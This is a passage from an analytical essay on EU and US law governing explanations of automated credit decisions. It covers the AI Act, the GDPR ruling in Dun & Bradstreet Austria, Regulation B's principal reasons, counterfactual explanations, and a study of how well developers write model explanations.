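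A company that modifies someone else's model may take on the original developer's duties under the AI Act. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the Act attaches consequences to fine-tuning without defining it. For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold for taking on those duties at one third of the computation used in the original training. Critics cited by Afdideh and colleagues object that some techniques change a model's behaviour substantially with almost no computation. The experiments on insecure code support this objection, since a small dataset had wide effects. Training on the lender's 5,000 replies would fall far below the threshold, however much it changed the chatbot.

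### Approving changes before developers make them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan for a model. The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

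Such plans do not apply to loans, but a similar one could let the lender retrain every year on condition that error rates did not rise for any group. This is a better use of process information than filing it, because it connects each choice to a test the new model has to pass. But two networks can pass the same test and still disagree about hundreds of applicants, so some people's results would change each year for no reason anyone could give them. The plans have also been less informative than they should be. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of past and current submissions that found persistent gaps in the technical details needed to judge a model's reliability.

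Under EU law, control over training can now count as a safeguard in one area. From 2 December 2026, the amended AI Act bans developers from supplying systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of children or intimate images of people without their consent, unless they have adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists cleaning the data and training the model to refuse among the possible measures. Under the preamble, however, these measures are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A developer that relies on a data filter therefore has to show that it works, not just describe it.

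### The ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. Article 22 covers such decisions when they have legal or similarly serious effects, and the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. When a company makes such a decision in connection with a contract, the person can give her own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

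Lawyers argued for years about whether those words create a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that they do. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

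An Austrian court asked what the agency had to tell CK. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must give this explanation however complex its system is. For a credit profile like CK's, the Austrian court could find it enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her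 personal data had been different. The agency also had to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

The Court tied the word "procedure" to the use of one person's data to obtain one result, so the lender cannot answer with an account of how it trained its network. The Court said that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, adds that she must also be able to understand how the company used them. The lender's statement about 400,000 old loans and three deleted columns would not meet either requirement. Handing over all 52,200 weights would also fail, because they are neither concise nor intelligible.

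If true, the lender's statement about the woman's card balance and four months of employment would probably be enough, because it gives the facts that counted in the decision and a change that would have reversed it. The judgment does not require the lender to mention that it could have trained an equally accurate network that would have approved her, since the explanation has to cover only the network it used.

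The Court also limited when a company can withhold information as a trade secret. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exception. A company that wants to withhold something must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can then check an explanation that the woman cannot check herself, but only if someone there can tell whether it matches the network.

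She may not need an explanation to find the mistake in her file. The GDPR separately entitles her to a copy of her personal data, so she could check all sixty facts and notice that the lender had recorded four months of employment instead of four years. With an explanation, she would know which fact to check first and whether correcting it was likely to matter.

### When a person makes the final decision

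The lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer approve each refusal. If the officer really considers each case, the decision is no longer fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act addresses this gap by covering decisions that a person or institution bases on a high-risk system's output, if they seriously affect someone. The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

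The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether the woman could use it before then. The exception for older systems might exempt the lender's network even after that date.

Article 86 would probably require the lender to explain more about the whole decision than about the network. For instance, the lender would have to say whether the officer could overrule the score and what else the officer considered. Strandburg worries about officials who do not know what a score already takes into account. That worry applies here, because an officer who does not understand the score will struggle to explain its role.

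### Principal reasons in American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have entitled applicants refused credit by American lenders to a statement of the specific principal reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender can't tell an applicant only that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

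In some respects this requires less than the Court of Justice does, since the lender could write "length of employment" without saying that four months was too short or how long would have been enough. But it is stricter than many companies would like, because a lender that uses a scoring system must disclose the factors that actually lowered the score, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repayment. The commentary's example is the age of a car. If the hour at which the woman posts on social media had decided the outcome, the lender would have to tell her so. It would not have to show that this was a good reason, which Selbst and Barocas think matters most.

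In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator for consumer lending, took the view that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. The Bureau can withdraw such guidance, and it withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the circular interpreted, require specific reasons with or without it.

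### Arguments for regulating the process

One advantage of rules about data and procedure is that regulators can enforce them before anyone gets hurt. The woman can ask for reasons only after the lender has refused her, and many refused applicants never ask. An inspector who read the lender's file before launch could object to its definition of default on behalf of every future applicant. Regulators also do not have to wait for advances in interpretability, since any developer can already record what data it used.

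Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, take this argument furthest. They claim that people affected by automated decisions rarely want to know about a model's internal mechanics, and instead ask which data the institution used, with what priority and under whose control. Their proposal treats training data like an investment portfolio. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the training data that comes from category *i*, the institution chooses the shares to

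$$\text{maximise } I(p) \quad \text{subject to } G(p) \le c \ \text{ and } \ a_i \le p_i \le b_i$$

Here *I* measures how well a model trained on the mixture performs, and *G* is the risk the mixture carries, for example from unfairness or poor documentation. The regulator sets the cap *c* and the limits *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, and can ban a category. It might let the lender use up to 30 percent credit bureau data but no social media data. The lender could then defend its decisions by citing an approved mixture, and consumers would receive a report on it.

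This could be a useful way to regulate a lender's choices, but it would answer the woman poorly, because every applicant would get the same report. The shipping experiments also showed that the shares are an unreliable guide to influence. The postponement of the EU's high-risk rules suggests that process rules, too, can depend on methods that do not exist yet. Developers can easily record their data, but there are not yet agreed standards for how representative the data must be.

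### Arguments for requiring reasons

The Court of Justice based the right to reasons on the right to contest a decision, because a person who does not understand why a decision went against her cannot effectively give her view or challenge it. Records that only a regulator reads do not help her do either, because a regulator may have thousands of systems to supervise and no particular interest in her loan. Requiring reasons also exposes mistakes that no audit of the training would reveal, since an inspector could approve all 400,000 old loans without ever seeing the woman's file.

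But the reasons for one refusal do not show whether the lender treats her ethnic group fairly. Checking that requires test results for many applicants, which the technical documentation is meant to provide. A lawyer challenging both the decision and the system would need the reasons and the test results.

None of these laws lets a lender substitute documentation for reasons. The AI Act leaves GDPR rights intact, so a lender with a perfect Annex IV file would still owe the woman an explanation. A lender that explains its decisions well must still keep records. The table shows the likely outcomes of applying the two best-established duties to five answers the lender might give, though a court could decide differently on the facts.

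| The lender's answer | Enough under the GDPR? | Enough under US credit law? |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was too low." | No | No, the regulation rules it out |
| "We trained the network on 400,000 of our own loans." | No | No |
| A file with all 52,200 weights | No | No |
| "Card balance; length of employment." | Doubtful without more detail | Yes, if these were the principal reasons |
| "With a balance under half your limit, we would have approved you." | Probably | Probably, if no other principal reason is missing |

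### How much understanding a reason requires

The lender can write the last answer in the table without understanding its network's weights. It needs to run the network only twice, once on the woman's real file *x* and once on a copy *x*′ with a lower card balance:

$$f_w(x) = 0.11 > 0.08 \qquad\qquad f_w(x') = 0.07 \le 0.08$$

The resulting statement is exactly true of the network, because it reports two of the network's outputs. Rudin's objection to simplified formulas, which might fail in her case, therefore does not apply. In this respect the law requires much less than interpretability researchers hope to provide. But, as Huang and Grote warned, the lender can still choose which true statement to give. If it mentioned only her balance, she might never discover the mistake in her employment record.

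American law addresses this by requiring the lender to give the principal reasons, so the lender has to rank the facts. This is harder than it sounds, even with a simple scorecard that gives points for each fact. The commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method, including comparing the applicant's points for each fact with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the woman gets 10 points for her card balance and 5 for her time in the job. If people who only just passed average 25 and 18, she falls 15 points short on her balance and 13 on her job, so her balance comes first. If all applicants average 30 and 28, the shortfalls are 20 and 23, and her job comes first. In practice the lender would list both, so the order matters little here, but the choice of method could matter to an applicant who scored poorly on ten facts when the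 form has room for only four reasons.

A neural network does not assign separate points to each fact about the applicant, so the lender has to estimate each fact's contribution with a post hoc method, and the estimate may misrepresent the network. Rudin's objection has legal force here because the law requires the actual reasons, not plausible ones. A list of the past loans that most influenced the decision would not provide those reasons either. With an interpretable model, the lender could read the contributions directly. The law does not require such a model, but using one would make it easier for the lender to show that its reasons were accurate.

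The law requires a faithful account of the factors that decided the case. When a loan decision is based on sixty facts, a lender can often meet this standard by changing facts in the file and checking whether the decision changes. The standard would be much harder to meet if a chatbot read ten pages of correspondence before recommending a refusal, because there is no fixed list of facts to change. An investigator could edit the letters and see when the recommendation changed, as Karvonen and colleagues did with prompts, but could not test every combination of edits.

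### Whether developers can write the explanations

An accurate explanation is of little use if the recipient cannot understand it. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) tested whether rules lead developers to write good explanations. The 194 participants were graduate students on a course about building machine learning systems, and most had worked as data scientists or software engineers. Each spent about eight hours explaining a device that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, writing one explanation of the system in general and another of a single patient's result.

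In the first experiment, 124 participants received a policy to follow. Some got one sentence from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. Some were told the purpose was to preserve people's dignity, and others that it was to help people work with the device. Neither the detail nor the purpose made much difference. Participants often claimed to have complied when they clearly had not.

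In the second experiment, the other 70 participants all got the detailed policy, and their grades depended on following it. Compliance improved for most requirements but remained low for some. Only 20 percent stated which personal data the device used for its decision, although stating this is close to the minimum the Court of Justice would expect. Forty-seven percent explained how to report misuse or harm. Across both experiments, only four explanations for individuals met the required reading level of a thirteen- or fourteen-year-old.

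Nahar and colleagues judged that 88 percent of the explanations would be incomprehensible to anyone without machine learning expertise. Almost everyone in the first experiment highlighted parts of the patient's eye scan, often without explaining what the highlighting meant. One participant printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top edge of the image had contributed. Stricter enforcement did not fix this, though it led more participants to discuss the device's limits and how people would use it.

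The participants had no access to patients or nurses, and a company would have more time and could hire specialists. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on the intended audience. But the participants had just had lectures and a lab session on explaining models, so ordinary developers might well do worse. The results are good evidence that a legal duty to explain will not produce useful explanations unless someone teaches developers to write them or gives the job to people who can.

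Process explanations were no easier to read. Many of the general explanations described the training data and gave technical test scores that would mean little to a nurse. The paper gives some support to Yalta and Yalta's view of what people want, since it reports that users tend to care more about what data a system uses and whether outsiders have audited it than about technical detail. But users who want to know about the data still need someone to describe it in plain words.

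The best explanations for patients were short. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described what it could do to their sight, and advised them to see a specialist urgently. Clinicians the researchers had interviewed preferred even less detail than most of the good explanations gave. A developer could write such a message without understanding the network. It would tell the patient what to do next, but if they thought the result was wrong, it would not help them work out why.
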